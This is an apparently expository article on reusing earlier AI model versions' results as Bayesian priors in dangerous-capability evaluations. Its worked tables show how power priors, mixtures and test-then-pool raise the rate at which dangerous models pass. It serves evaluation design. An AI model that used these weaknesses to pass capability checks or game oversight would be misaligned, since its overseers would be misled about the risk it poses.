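# Using Earlier Model Versions' Results in Bayesian Dangerous-Capability Evaluations

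## What a dangerous-capability evaluation decides, and the two ways it can be wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers run most of these tests themselves, usually shortly before a release, and use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs and whether to release it at all. Evaluators see only a limited number of attempts and have to infer from them how other attempts would go, which is an old problem in statistics. Drug regulators have dealt with it for decades, and clinical trial statisticians have formal methods for using data from an old trial in place of some of the data in a new one. AI developers release similar models in quick succession, so the same methods might shorten the testing of each new version.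 Whether they could do so without increasing the number of dangerous models that pass is less clear.

### Who runs the evaluations, and on what

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard, points out that developers have promised dangerous-capability evaluations in their own safety policies, in voluntary commitments to the White House and under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), a report from an industry body, describes the basic design that the safety policies share. The developer names in advance a capability that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, then tests whether a given model has it.

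Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a recent example (a system card is the document a developer publishes with a release). Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold and judged that it had not crossed the higher one. The company ran most of the tests itself and used outside evaluators for some. Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body set up in 2023, has studied more than 30 leading systems.

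In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design safe proxy tasks to stand in for the harmful ones, try to get the model to do the proxy tasks, and trigger some action, such as holding back the release, if it can. The procedure assumes that a model which fails the proxy tasks probably lacks the dangerous capability, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can always justify this assumption. Evaluators who prompt a model badly or give it poor tools will record failures where a more skilled user could have succeeded, and running more attempts does not fix this. The error rates below assume that the tasks and prompting are sound, and cover only errors due to chance.

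What exactly the evaluators test also needs a word. Developers save copies of a model at various points during training, and call them checkpoints or snapshots. A "version" can mean one of these copies or a finished model with a name of its own. Anthropic tests several snapshots and makes its final determination from the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Copies that share a name may perform quite differently. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete a second simulation at all. A newer checkpoint of the same model completed the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

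### Why reuse is tempting

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, an AISI paper on ending tests early, calculates how many model calls a large set of tests requires. With 200 tasks of 1,000 items each, and five repetitions per item because a model's answers vary between tries, the total is one million calls to a single model. Every new release needs fresh testing, and a fair comparison often means re-running its predecessor too. Tests of agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools, can cost far more per attempt. Pilditch notes that a single task in some agent benchmarks uses hundreds of US dollars' worth of tokens, the fragments of text by which developers price a model's work.

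Costs vary widely. AISI reports that its cyber runs cost about $10 on average and under $60 at most, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, but it found that on hard tasks each further gain in success rate takes an exponentially larger budget. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, costs several hundred dollars, and that one pass through a related set with longer tasks costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Trials with human participants are slower. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices worked in a real laboratory over eight weeks, in up to 39 sessions of four hours each.

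The case for reusing old results depends on how much the test costs. Sixty runs at $10 each cost $600, so a developer has little reason to economise on them. The saving could be large when each observation requires a long agent run or a person in a laboratory. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that rerunning full human trials too often could halt the whole process, and they propose forecasting a new model's effect from experimental data on older models.

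Evaluators also have little time. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the more demanding assessments take from a few days to a couple of weeks, longer if something worrying turns up. Anthropic dated five system cards within fourteen weeks in 2026: those for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 28), Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 9), Claude Sonnet 5 (June 30), Claude Opus 5 (July 24), and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1).

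Developers already use earlier results informally. The Forum describes lighter assessments for models that look like small improvements on ones already tested. Anthropic may leave out costly human trials for models that do not push the frontier, because it considers them unlikely to change the risk assessment. A formal method would give the earlier result a numerical weight, so anyone could work out what errors follow from using it.

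### One test, worked through

Suppose an evaluator gives a model n tasks. The attempts are independent, and each has the same chance p of success. The evaluator treats a model with a p of 10% or more as dangerous; that 10% is the threshold. To pass the model is to decide that it lies below the threshold. Nobody knows p, and the evaluator sees only the number of successes, y. (Real tests are messier. Repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, so 60 attempts spread over six tasks carry less information than 60 different tasks.)

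The decision can be wrong in two ways. False reassurance means passing a model that is really at or above the threshold, and a false alarm means failing to pass one that is below it.

Classical testing starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that is kept unless there is strong enough evidence against it. Suppose the null is that the model is dangerous. The type I error rate is the chance of rejecting a true null, which here means passing a dangerous model (false reassurance). Power is the chance of rejecting a false null, which here means passing a model that is below the threshold.

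The simplest rule passes a model only if it never succeeds. A model at exactly 10% fails a single attempt with probability 0.9 and fails 29 in a row with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. With 28 attempts the figure is 5.2%, so 29 is the smallest test that holds false reassurance to 5%. Models above the threshold slip through less often (0.9% of the time at a true rate of 15%), and the evaluator therefore needs to check only the threshold itself. A rule that tolerates a success or two needs a longer test:

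| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of passing if true rate is 10% | If 5% | If 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% |

A table like this shows a design's operating characteristics, meaning how often it reaches right and wrong decisions, calculated before any data is collected. All three designs give the same protection against a dangerous model, but the designs with more attempts raise fewer false alarms about a harmless one. A model whose true success rate is 2% sets off a false alarm 44% of the time with 29 attempts, because one success is enough, and 12% of the time with 61. A model with a true rate of 5% fails more often than it passes under every design in the table.

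The number of attempts needed also depends on the threshold. If evaluators regarded a 1% success rate as dangerous, the shortest test would need 299 attempts with no successes.

### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis describes uncertainty about p with a probability distribution. The prior is the distribution before the new data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of p; for y successes in n attempts, it is proportional to pʸ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior, the distribution after the data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the prior as capturing "the pre-study information" (quoted in Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Issues Guidance on Modernizing Statistical Methods for Clinical Trials*, 2026). That information can include earlier trials. FDA's *Use of Bayesian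 Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of the agency's draft guidance, lists "borrowing" from previous trials among its examples.

Under a flat prior, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the model has a 90% probability of being dangerous before any testing. After 29 attempts without a success, the posterior probability of danger is 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%.

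That looks like the classical answer, but the two numbers measure different things. The 4.2% is a degree of belief that this model is dangerous, given these data and this prior. The 4.7% is how often the test would pass a model at the 10% threshold, whatever anyone believed beforehand. If the evaluator passes any model whose posterior probability of danger is below 5%, 28 clean attempts are enough under the flat prior, but a model at the threshold then passes 5.2% of the time, slightly over the limit. Calibration means adjusting the decision rule until the error rate is back within its limit, which here takes one more attempt. The posterior probability and the error rate are close because a flat prior carries little information. They can differ much more when the prior includes an earlier version's results.

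### Which error the 5% limits

What counts as a type I error depends on which claim is chosen as the null. Many studies start from the opposite claim, that the model is harmless, and limit the chance of a false alarm. This does not limit how often a dangerous model passes. Suppose the null is "the true rate is at most 2%" and the evaluator caps false alarms at 5%. With 29 attempts and an alarm at three or more successes, false alarms occur at most 2% of the time, but a model with a true rate of exactly 10% now passes 43% of the time. With only 10 attempts and an alarm at two or more successes, the test still meets the cap, with false alarms below 2%, but the same dangerous model passes 74% of the time.

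The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues illustrates the problem. It tested the null hypothesis that access to AI models did not help novices. Of those with access, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, and the difference was far from significant. But so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. It would therefore have missed a real doubling about 64% of the time. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They had planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group would finish.

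A study whose null hypothesis is that the model is harmless can still guard against false reassurance, but only through its power, which depends on guesses of this kind. Vaccaro and colleagues, who consider missing a real danger worse than raising a false alarm, ask for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also want researchers to follow up a non-significant result with an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof back on the claim of safety by requiring them to show that the effect lies within limits fixed in advance.

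*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes detecting a difference between two models from setting an upper limit on one model's rate of harmful output. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model, while the 299 clean attempts mentioned above would be enough to show that a single model's rate is below 1%. A test may therefore be too small to tell a new version from an old one but large enough to show that the new version's rate is below the limit.

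From here on, the null hypothesis is "the model is dangerous" unless stated otherwise. A type I error is therefore a false reassurance, and more power means fewer false alarms.

### The question, and four answers to it

Suppose an earlier version failed all 20 of its attempts. If the evaluator counts those failures in full, the new version needs only nine more failures to reach the required 29. But if training has raised the new version's success rate to exactly 10%, it will still fail all nine attempts 39% of the time. Can evaluators shorten tests by counting earlier results, perhaps at a discount (as with a power prior, which gives old data less weight than new), without passing dangerous models more often?

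There are four main positions on using an earlier version's results. The strictest is to keep false reassurance at 5% for every model at or above the threshold, whatever the earlier version did. Borrowing then reduces neither the number of attempts nor the rate of false alarms. A more permissive position is to accept a higher rate of false reassurance, up to a ceiling stated in advance, in return for fewer attempts or fewer false alarms. A third is to judge a design by its average error over the true rates the new version might plausibly have, so that an unlikely worst case counts for less. The fourth is to leave the earlier version's score out of the verdict and reuse only what past testing has revealed about the questions, such as their difficulty, so that a shorter test can measure the new version on its own.

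## How results from an earlier version become a prior

An evaluator who uses an earlier version's results to assess a new version has to decide how much weight to give them. Giving them full weight assumes that both versions succeed at the same rate, while ignoring them discards information that may well be relevant. Most methods for giving them partial weight come from clinical trials that reuse the control arms of older trials. Static borrowing fixes the weight of the old data in advance, while dynamic borrowing lowers it when the new data differ from the old.

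Suppose an earlier version succeeded on 2 of 100 tasks, and the evaluator tests the new version on ten. The threshold is again 10%, and the new version passes if the posterior probability that its success rate is below 10% exceeds 0.95. Without the old results, the new version cannot pass on ten tasks under a flat prior, because even failing all ten raises that probability only to 0.69.

### The power prior

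In ordinary Bayesian updating, the evaluator would start from an initial prior π₀(p), which describes beliefs before either version was tested, multiply it by the likelihood of the old data, and use the result as the prior for the new version. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, added one number to this, the discount factor a0:

prior(p) ∝ L(p; old data)^a0 × π₀(p), with a0 between 0 and 1

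At a0 = 1 the old data count in full, and at a0 = 0 only the initial prior is left. Between these values, raising the old data's likelihood to the power a0 flattens it. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, a reanalysis of two cancer trials, notes that a smaller a0 gives the prior heavier tails, which puts more probability on success rates far from the old one.

With counts of successes the algebra is short. A Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and the flat prior is Beta(1, 1). The likelihood of 2 successes in 100 is proportional to p² × (1 − p)^98. With a0 = 0.5 this becomes p × (1 − p)^49, which has the form of a Beta(2, 50). In general, y₀ successes in n₀ old attempts turn a Beta(α, β) initial prior into

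Beta(α + a0·y₀, β + a0·(n₀ − y₀))

and the new data then add their own successes and failures to the two numbers. A discount of 0.5 therefore treats 2 successes in 100 as if they were 1 in 50, with the same observed rate and half the evidence.

Beta(2, 50) already puts probability 0.969 on success rates below 10%, so the rule would pass the new version before anyone had tested it. Drug trials have the same problem. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) warns that undiscounted adult results would often meet the success criterion for a children's trial on their own. Lowering a0 to 0.4 would avoid this here, because the prior alone would then give about 0.94, just short of a pass.

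After ten attempts with y successes, the posterior is Beta(2 + y, 60 − y). The probability that the success rate is below the 10% threshold is 0.987 with no successes, 0.951 with one and 0.871 with two, so the new version passes with 0 or 1 success. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% passes 74% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 20% passes 38% of the time.

The 0.951 leaves a 4.9% probability of danger. A model at the threshold has the same chance of succeeding at most twice in 61 attempts, which was one of the acceptable designs for a test without borrowing. The arithmetic is the same, but here the new version makes only ten attempts instead of all 61, because the prior supplies the rest.

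Viele, Berry and colleagues, in *Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials*, warn that a fixed discount factor does not cap the error rate in a trial that compares a drug with a control arm. If patients in the new control arm do much better than the old results suggest, borrowing from those results lowers the estimate for the control arm and makes a useless drug look good. The larger the gap between the old and new control rates, the more often this happens. A test against a fixed threshold is less exposed because its error rate is highest at the threshold itself, though that maximum is still high, at 74%.

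### How many observations a prior is worth

The effective sample size of a prior is the number of observations that would provide the same information. For a Beta(a, b) prior it is a + b, so Beta(2, 50) is equivalent to 52 attempts. Fifty of them come from the earlier version (a0 × n₀) and two from the flat initial prior. The prior outweighs the ten new attempts by about five to one, and an evaluator could have calculated this before running them.

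Outside such simple cases the measures disagree. Lesaffre, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *A review of dynamic borrowing methods with applications in pharmaceutical research*, describe several. One compares the curvature of the prior with that of a posterior based on m observations and looks for the m that fits best. Another, the expected local-information-ratio, averages the prior's information, relative to that of a single observation, over all plausible values. A third, due to Malec, waits for the new data and asks how much the prior has narrowed the posterior:

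n × (variance with a flat prior ÷ variance with the informative prior) − n

If the new version fails all ten attempts, this formula gives Beta(2, 50) an effective sample size of about 109 attempts, more than the earlier version made. The prior pulls the estimate towards very low success rates, where results vary little from one test to the next, and the formula treats that low variation as extra information. An effective sample size therefore means little unless the evaluator also says which measure produced it.

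### Estimating the discount factor

Nothing in the power prior says what a0 should be. One response is to treat a0 as unknown, give it a prior of its own and let the new data update it. Ibrahim and Chen's original way of doing this, the joint power prior, simply multiplies the three pieces together:

L(p; old data)^a0 × π₀(p) × π(a0)

*Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis*, by Ye, Han and colleagues, traces a flaw in this method to constants in the likelihood. If the evaluator records the old results one by one, the likelihood is p² × (1 − p)^98. If the evaluator records only the total, the likelihood is also multiplied by 4,950, the number of ways to place 2 successes among 100 attempts. Such a constant cancels out in ordinary Bayesian analysis, but here it becomes 4,950^a0, which changes with a0 and so affects which values of a0 look probable.

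Suppose that all values of a0 in the example are equally likely at the start. Under the joint power prior, the old data alone make a0 = 0 about 500,000 times as probable as a0 = 1 if the record lists individual results, and 101 times as probable if it gives only the total. Both records describe the same test, and the new version has not yet made any attempts. These ratios are consistent with simulations reported by Lesaffre and colleagues, in which the joint power prior tends to push a0 towards zero even when old and new data agree.

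The remedy is to divide by the constant that makes the prior for p a proper distribution at each value of a0:

C(a0) = ∫ L(p; old data)^a0 × π₀(p) dp

Any constant factor in the likelihood now appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The result is the normalized power prior. In the example, it is the Beta(1 + 2·a0, 1 + 98·a0) density multiplied by the prior for a0, and only the new data can change the evaluator's opinion of a0.

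With a uniform prior on a0, the new version passes after no successes (with a probability of about 0.97) and fails after one (about 0.86). This is stricter than fixing a0 at 0.5, because a single success makes low values of a0 more plausible. However, the new data usually provide little information about a0. Lesaffre and colleagues applied the method to two leukaemia trials whose control arms had similar response rates, 81.9% in the old trial and 82.6% in the new. Even with hundreds of patients in each, the 95% interval for a0 ran from 0.06 to 0.98. More patients would not have narrowed it much. For normally distributed data with a known variance, if both trials measure exactly the same thing and a0 has a uniform prior, the average of a0 levels off at 0.6 as the new trial grows. Binomial data behave similarly. Agreement between two sets of results is only weak evidence that they have the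 same source, and the method never pools them completely.

An empirical Bayes power prior skips the prior on a0 and picks the single value under which the new data would have been most probable:

â0 = the a0 that maximises ∫ L(p; new data) × prior(p | a0) dp

In the example, â0 is 1 after ten failures, so the old results count in full. One success lowers it to about 0.13, and the new version does not pass because the probability that its success rate is below 10% is only about 0.64. In the leukaemia trials, the method set a0 at almost 1, while the normalized power prior gave a median of 0.57. Lesaffre and colleagues object that a single number does not show how uncertain the right amount of borrowing is. The example supports their objection, since the result of one attempt moves â0 from 1 to 0.13.

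*Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Extrapolation of Treatment Effects* (Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues, 2025) includes a variant that uses the largest a0 at which the new data would not be too surprising. It sets the limit on surprise so that the type I error rate meets a target. In the paper's simulations, the target was 6.5% and the null hypothesis was that the drug does not work.

### Testing for agreement first

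Test-then-pool is the simplest kind of dynamic borrowing. The evaluator runs a significance test of whether the old and new success rates differ, then drops the old data if the difference is significant and counts them in full if it is not. A stricter significance level leads to more pooling, because the difference must be larger before the evaluator drops the old data.

In the example, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.25 for one success in ten against the earlier version's 2 in 100, and 0.04 for two successes. At the 5% level, the evaluator pools the old and new results after 0 or 1 success and discards the old results after two. The posterior probability that the success rate is below 10% is 0.997 after one success and 0.09 after two. Viele and colleagues call such jumps "cliffs". In their own example, 65 of 100 patients in an old control arm had responded. The method used all the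 old data when 109 of 200 new control patients responded, and none when 108 did.

In this evaluation, the cutoff for borrowing comes too late to change which models pass. The new version still passes with 0 or 1 success, as it did under the fixed discount, so just as many dangerous models pass. The method borrows unless a test finds a difference between the versions, and with ten attempts the test has little power to find one. Fauvel and colleagues also examine a version that pools only if the evaluator can show that the two rates are within a stated margin of each other. If the margin is narrow, ten attempts will rarely be enough to show this.

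Two other methods replace the cliff with a slope. One computes a0 from the p-value q of such an equivalence test:

a0 = (1 − q)^(k/(1 − q))

When the evidence for equivalence is strong, q is near 0 and a0 is near 1. The constant k controls how fast borrowing falls as that evidence weakens.

The other is the elastic prior. The evaluator picks a statistic T that measures disagreement between old and new data, for example a chi-squared statistic, and converts it into a weight between 0 and 1:

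g(T) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(a + b·log T))

The evaluator then multiplies the variance of the prior based on the old data by 1/g(T), so strong disagreement produces a wide prior that carries little weight. The evaluator chooses a and b by simulation so that borrowing is strong when the two versions really are alike and weak when they differ by an amount that matters. In the example, the chi-squared statistic is 0.2 after no successes, 2.2 after one and 8.4 after two. Almost any sensible curve would give heavy borrowing at 0.2 and very little at 8.4. Whether the new version passes with one success depends on where the evaluator sets the curve to fall.

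### Modelling the change between versions

The power prior assumes that both versions have the same success rate and discounts the old data in case they do not. Other methods assume that the rates differ and model the size of the difference. They usually work with the log odds of success, θ = log(p/(1 − p)), because it can take any value and so suits a normal distribution.

A hierarchical model treats the versions as draws from a common distribution:

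θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_new ~ N(μ, τ²)

The standard deviation τ controls how much the estimate for the new version borrows from earlier results. If τ is near zero, all versions are nearly identical and the old results are highly informative about the new one, while a large τ makes them almost uninformative. The evaluator gives τ a prior and updates it with the data, so a surprising new result raises the estimate of τ and weakens the borrowing.

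The meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior is what such a model predicts for the next member of the series before the new data arrive. If τ and the sampling variances σₖ² of the old estimates are known, and μ has a flat prior, it is

θ_new ~ N(Σwₖθ̂ₖ/Σwₖ, 1/Σwₖ + τ²), with wₖ = 1/(σₖ² + τ²)

Here θ̂ₖ is the estimate from old study k. The last term of the variance limits how much the prior can borrow from the old studies. The variance never falls below τ², however many attempts the old versions made, because the next version may still differ from all of them.

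In practice the evaluator has to estimate τ, which is hard to do from a few old studies. In *Including historical data in the analysis of clinical trials*, van Rosmalen, Dejardin and colleagues fitted the model to survival data from a leukaemia trial and two earlier ones. The 95% interval for τ ran from 0.01 to 0.65, from practically no difference between trials to a large one. With so few studies, the estimate depends heavily on the prior on τ. They also point out that the model assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the studies carries no information. A trend over time breaks this assumption, and successive versions of an AI model have an obvious order.

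With a single earlier version it is more natural to model the change directly. Pocock did this in 1976, treating the difference between old and new control groups as a normal variable with mean zero and a variance that the researcher sets in advance. The commensurate prior instead gives the variance its own prior and estimates it:

θ_new ~ N(θ_old, s²)

The prior for the new version has variance σ_old² + s², where σ_old² is the variance of the old estimate. A prior that favours small values of s makes the new estimate borrow strongly from the old one. Fauvel and colleagues tried five priors for s because the method has no obvious default.

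The two families are closer than they look. For normal data and one old study, Lesaffre and colleagues cite a proof that a fixed power prior and a MAP prior coincide when

a0 = 1 ÷ (1 + 2τ²n₀/σ²)

where σ² is the variance of a single observation. This gives a way to read a discount factor as a claim about the world. On the log-odds scale, a0 = 0.5 in the example corresponds to a τ of about 0.5. A typical change from one version to the next would then double or halve the odds of success. (The figure is rough, since the normal approximation is poor with only two successes.) A rise from 2% to 10% multiplies the odds by more than five, about 2.4 standard deviations away. An evaluator who thinks that new training could easily produce such a rise should not be using a0 = 0.5.

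### The mixture prior

A robust mixture prior combines two explanations. One component is an informative prior built from the old data, such as a power prior or a MAP prior, and the other is a vague prior that ignores them:

prior(p) = w × informative(p) + (1 − w) × vague(p)

The weight w is the evaluator's probability, before the test, that the old results are relevant. Lesaffre and colleagues mention 0.1 as a usual weight for a vague component in a MAP prior. The example is more cautious and gives Beta(2, 50) and the vague Beta(1, 1) a weight of 0.5 each. This weight is different from the discount of 0.5, and the example applies one after the other. Fauvel and colleagues note that a mixture weight has no natural equivalent among discount factors.

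The new data update the weight according to how well each component predicted them:

w′ = w·m₁ ÷ (w·m₁ + (1 − w)·m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities that the informative and the vague component gave in advance to the result that occurred. Beta(2, 50) gives ten failures a probability of (50 × 51)/(60 × 61), or 0.697. The flat prior regards all eleven possible counts as equally likely, so it gives ten failures 1/11, or 0.091. The weight on the old results therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.697/(0.697 + 0.091), which is 0.88. The posterior probability of being below 10% is the average of the two components' answers, using the new weights: 0.88 × 0.987 + 0.12 × 0.686, or 0.953.

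| Successes in 10 | Chance if true rate is 10% | Chance if 20% | Probability below 10%, Beta(2, 50) | Weight on old results, mixture | Probability below 10%, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 11% | 0.987 | 0.88 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 39% | 27% | 0.951 | 0.72 | 0.771 |
| 2 | 19% | 30% | 0.871 | 0.38 | 0.384 |
| 3 | 6% | 20% | 0.742 | 0.10 | 0.092 |

Now a model passes only if it has no successes, and then only narrowly. The chance of false reassurance falls to 35% when the true success rate is at the threshold and to 11% when it is 20%. By Malec's measure, the mixture is equivalent to about 32 attempts after no successes and 7 after one. After two, the figure is slightly negative, because the two components imply such different success rates that the posterior is wider than under the flat prior alone.

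Other methods lead to the same result. The last column of the next table shows the benefit, which is the chance that a new version passes if it is as harmless as the old one appeared to be.

| Use of the old results | Passes with | False reassurance at 10% | At 20% | Passes a model at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored (flat prior) | never | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Counted in full | 0 to 3 successes | 99% | 88% | over 99% |
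| Power prior, a0 = 0.5 | 0 or 1 | 74% | 38% | 98% |
| Test-then-pool, 5% level | 0 or 1 | 74% | 38% | 98% |
| Normalized power prior, uniform a0 | 0 | 35% | 11% | 82% |
| Empirical Bayes power prior | 0 | 35% | 11% | 82% |
| Half-and-half mixture | 0 | 35% | 11% | 82% |

### Why ten attempts do not reveal the conflict

Prior-data conflict means that the new data would be surprising if the prior were right. Dynamic methods are supposed to detect this conflict and stop borrowing, but in the example they fail to do so for most models at the threshold. Such a model produces one success in ten on average, and exactly one success raises the mixture's weight on the old results from 0.5 to 0.72. The weight falls below 0.5 only with two or more successes, which a model at the threshold achieves 26% of the time.

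This is partly because ten attempts barely separate the rates in question. A model with a 2% success rate fails all ten attempts 82% of the time, and a model with a 10% success rate does so 35% of the time. Ten failures therefore favour the lower rate by a factor of only 2.3.

The rest of the reason lies in the vague component. The flat prior expects a success rate of 50% and spreads its bets over every count from 0 to 10, so it predicts any low count badly. One success in ten fits a 10% rate perfectly well, but neither component stands for a 10% rate in particular, and of the two on offer Beta(2, 50) comes closer. More attempts do not cure this quickly. In a test of 100 attempts, the weight on the old results drops below a half only at the twelfth success. The chance that a model exactly at the threshold passes also falls slowly:

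| New attempts | Flat prior | Beta(2, 50) | Half-and-half mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | never passes | 74% | 35% |
| 30 | 4.2% | 41% | 18% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 21% | 12% |

Lesaffre and colleagues warn against making the vague component too vague. The wider a prior is, the worse it predicts any particular result, so the informative component can receive most of the weight even when it is wrong, a problem known as Lindley's paradox. Replacing Beta(1, 1) with Beta(1, 9), which is centred on the threshold and worth ten attempts, gives the old results less weight after ten failures. The probability of being below 10% then drops from 0.953 to 0.938, and no result passes. The choice between these two vague components therefore decides whether the new version can pass.

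Even a well-chosen component cannot help in the cases that matter most, when a dangerous model passes under the mixture because it happened to fail all ten attempts. Ten failures do not conflict with 2 successes in 100. Dynamic borrowing reacts to successes, so it protects against a dangerous model only if the model succeeds on at least one attempt.

The length of the test also sets a limit that the prior cannot change. Any rule that can pass a model after ten attempts must pass one with no successes. A model at the threshold has no successes 35% of the time, so the rule will pass it at least that often. The prior determines only whether any result passes and, if so, how many successes are allowed. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* proves a much more general result of this kind, which is the main support for the strictest position on borrowing.

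## First position: hold the error rate fixed, and borrowing saves nothing

An evaluator who caps the rate of false reassurance at 5% for every dangerous model gains nothing from an earlier version's results. Annette Kopp-Schneider, Silvia Calderazzo and Manuel Wiesenfarth proved this for clinical trials in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (2020). Their proof covers both static and dynamic borrowing, and it applies to AI evaluations almost unchanged.

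### The theorem

A test is uniformly most powerful at the 5% level if its type I error rate never exceeds 5% and no other test within that limit has more power at any value in the alternative hypothesis. For an evaluator, such a test passes dangerous models at most 5% of the time and, within that limit, passes harmless ones as often as possible, whether their true success rate is 1%, 2% or 5%. Some problems have no such test, but one exists for comparing a count of successes with a single threshold and for many one-sided comparisons in clinical trials.

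A borrowing method uses both old and new results, but the evaluator already knows the old ones when designing the new test. Once the evaluator fills in those numbers, the method only specifies which new results lead to a pass. It is then a test of the new data alone, so it cannot beat the uniformly most powerful test of that data at the same error rate. The same argument applies to static and dynamic methods, although they may specify different passing results.

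### The proof for a count of successes

Suppose the new version makes n attempts, and the threshold is again 10%. Each possible number of successes y has a cost, which is the probability that a model at the threshold produces it. It also has a benefit, which is the probability that a harmless model with true rate p produces it. The evaluator can spend 5% on costs and wants the largest total benefit. The benefit per unit of cost is

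((1 − p)/0.9)ⁿ × [(p/(1 − p)) ÷ (0.1/0.9)]ʸ

Because p is below 10%, the term in square brackets is less than 1, so the ratio falls with every success. For a model at 2%, each extra success divides it by about 5.4. The evaluator should therefore put zero successes on the list first, then one, then two, until the 5% is used up. This gives the rule "pass if successes are at most k". The order is the same for every p below the threshold, so the same rule is best for every harmless model. Models above 10% pass less often than a model at 10%, so they stay within the limit too.

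The rule's rate of false reassurance is

Σ C(n, y) × 0.1ʸ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ʸ, summed from y = 0 to k

where C(n, y) is the number of ways to place y successes among n attempts. The formula contains n and k but no prior. Old results can persuade an evaluator to choose a larger k, but they cannot change the error rate that comes with it. Keeping the sum at or below 5% therefore takes the same 29, 46 or 61 attempts as a test that ignores the earlier version, or 76 and 89 if the evaluator allows three or four successes.

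With only ten attempts, as in the running example, no result is enough to pass a model under this limit. The evaluator could reach the 5% error rate only by randomly passing about one in seven of the models that fail all ten attempts. A harmless model with a 2% success rate would then pass 12% of the time. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth reject such randomised decisions as unacceptable in practice.

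A longer test shows how the prior changes k. In this example, the earlier version succeeded on 2 of 100 tasks, and the new version gets 61 attempts. The middle columns below show the posterior probability that the new version's success rate is under 10%.

| Successes in 61 | Flat prior | Power prior, a0 = 0.5 | Half-and-half mixture | Chance of this many or fewer at a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
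| 1 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.955 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.879 | 0.990 | 0.978 | 12.9% |
| 4 | 0.755 | 0.973 | 0.941 | 25.8% |
| 5 | 0.596 | 0.939 | 0.866 | 42.1% |

With a cutoff of 0.95, a model can pass with up to two successes under the flat prior, three under the mixture and four under the power prior. A harmless model with a 2% success rate passes 88% of the time under the flat prior, 97% under the mixture and 99% under the power prior. False reassurance rises from 4.9% under the flat prior to 12.9% under the mixture and 25.8% under the power prior. To bring it back below 5%, the evaluator must raise the cutoff to about 0.98 for the mixture and 0.995 for the power prior. The limit is then two successes under both, the same as under the flat prior.

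The paper's own example, in which 40 children receive a drug, follows the same pattern. The null hypothesis is that no more than 20% respond. The best test at the 5% level requires 13 responders and has an actual error rate of 4.3%. Borrowing from an adult trial in which 12 of 40 patients responded lowers the requirement to 12 under a power prior, a mixture prior or a hierarchical model, which raises the error rate to about 9%. An empirical Bayes power prior lowers the requirement to 11 and raises the error rate to about 16%. Stricter cutoffs, between 0.97 and 0.99, return every method to 13.

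Some borrowing rules even have less power than the ordinary test. The paper constructs one that uses an adult trial with 30 responders in 100 only if the children's response rate is also exactly 30%. Under this rule, 12 responders among the children give a higher posterior probability than 13, 14 or 15. When the statisticians tighten the cutoff until the error rate is below 5%, the drug succeeds with 12 responders or with at least 16, but fails with 13. No regulator would accept such a rule, and its power is much lower than the ordinary test's.

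### Why a limit on false alarms does not help

The theorem applies to whichever claim is the null hypothesis, so an evaluator can easily hold the wrong error rate fixed. Suppose the null is "the model is harmless", meaning that its true success rate is at most 2%, and the evaluator raises an alarm if the posterior probability of a higher rate exceeds 0.95. The new version makes ten attempts, and the earlier one again succeeded on 2 of 100.

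| Use of the old results | Alarm at | False alarms at a true rate of 2% | Models at 10% that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored (flat prior) | 1 or more successes | 18% | 35% |
| Power prior, a0 = 0.5 | 2 or more | 1.6% | 74% |
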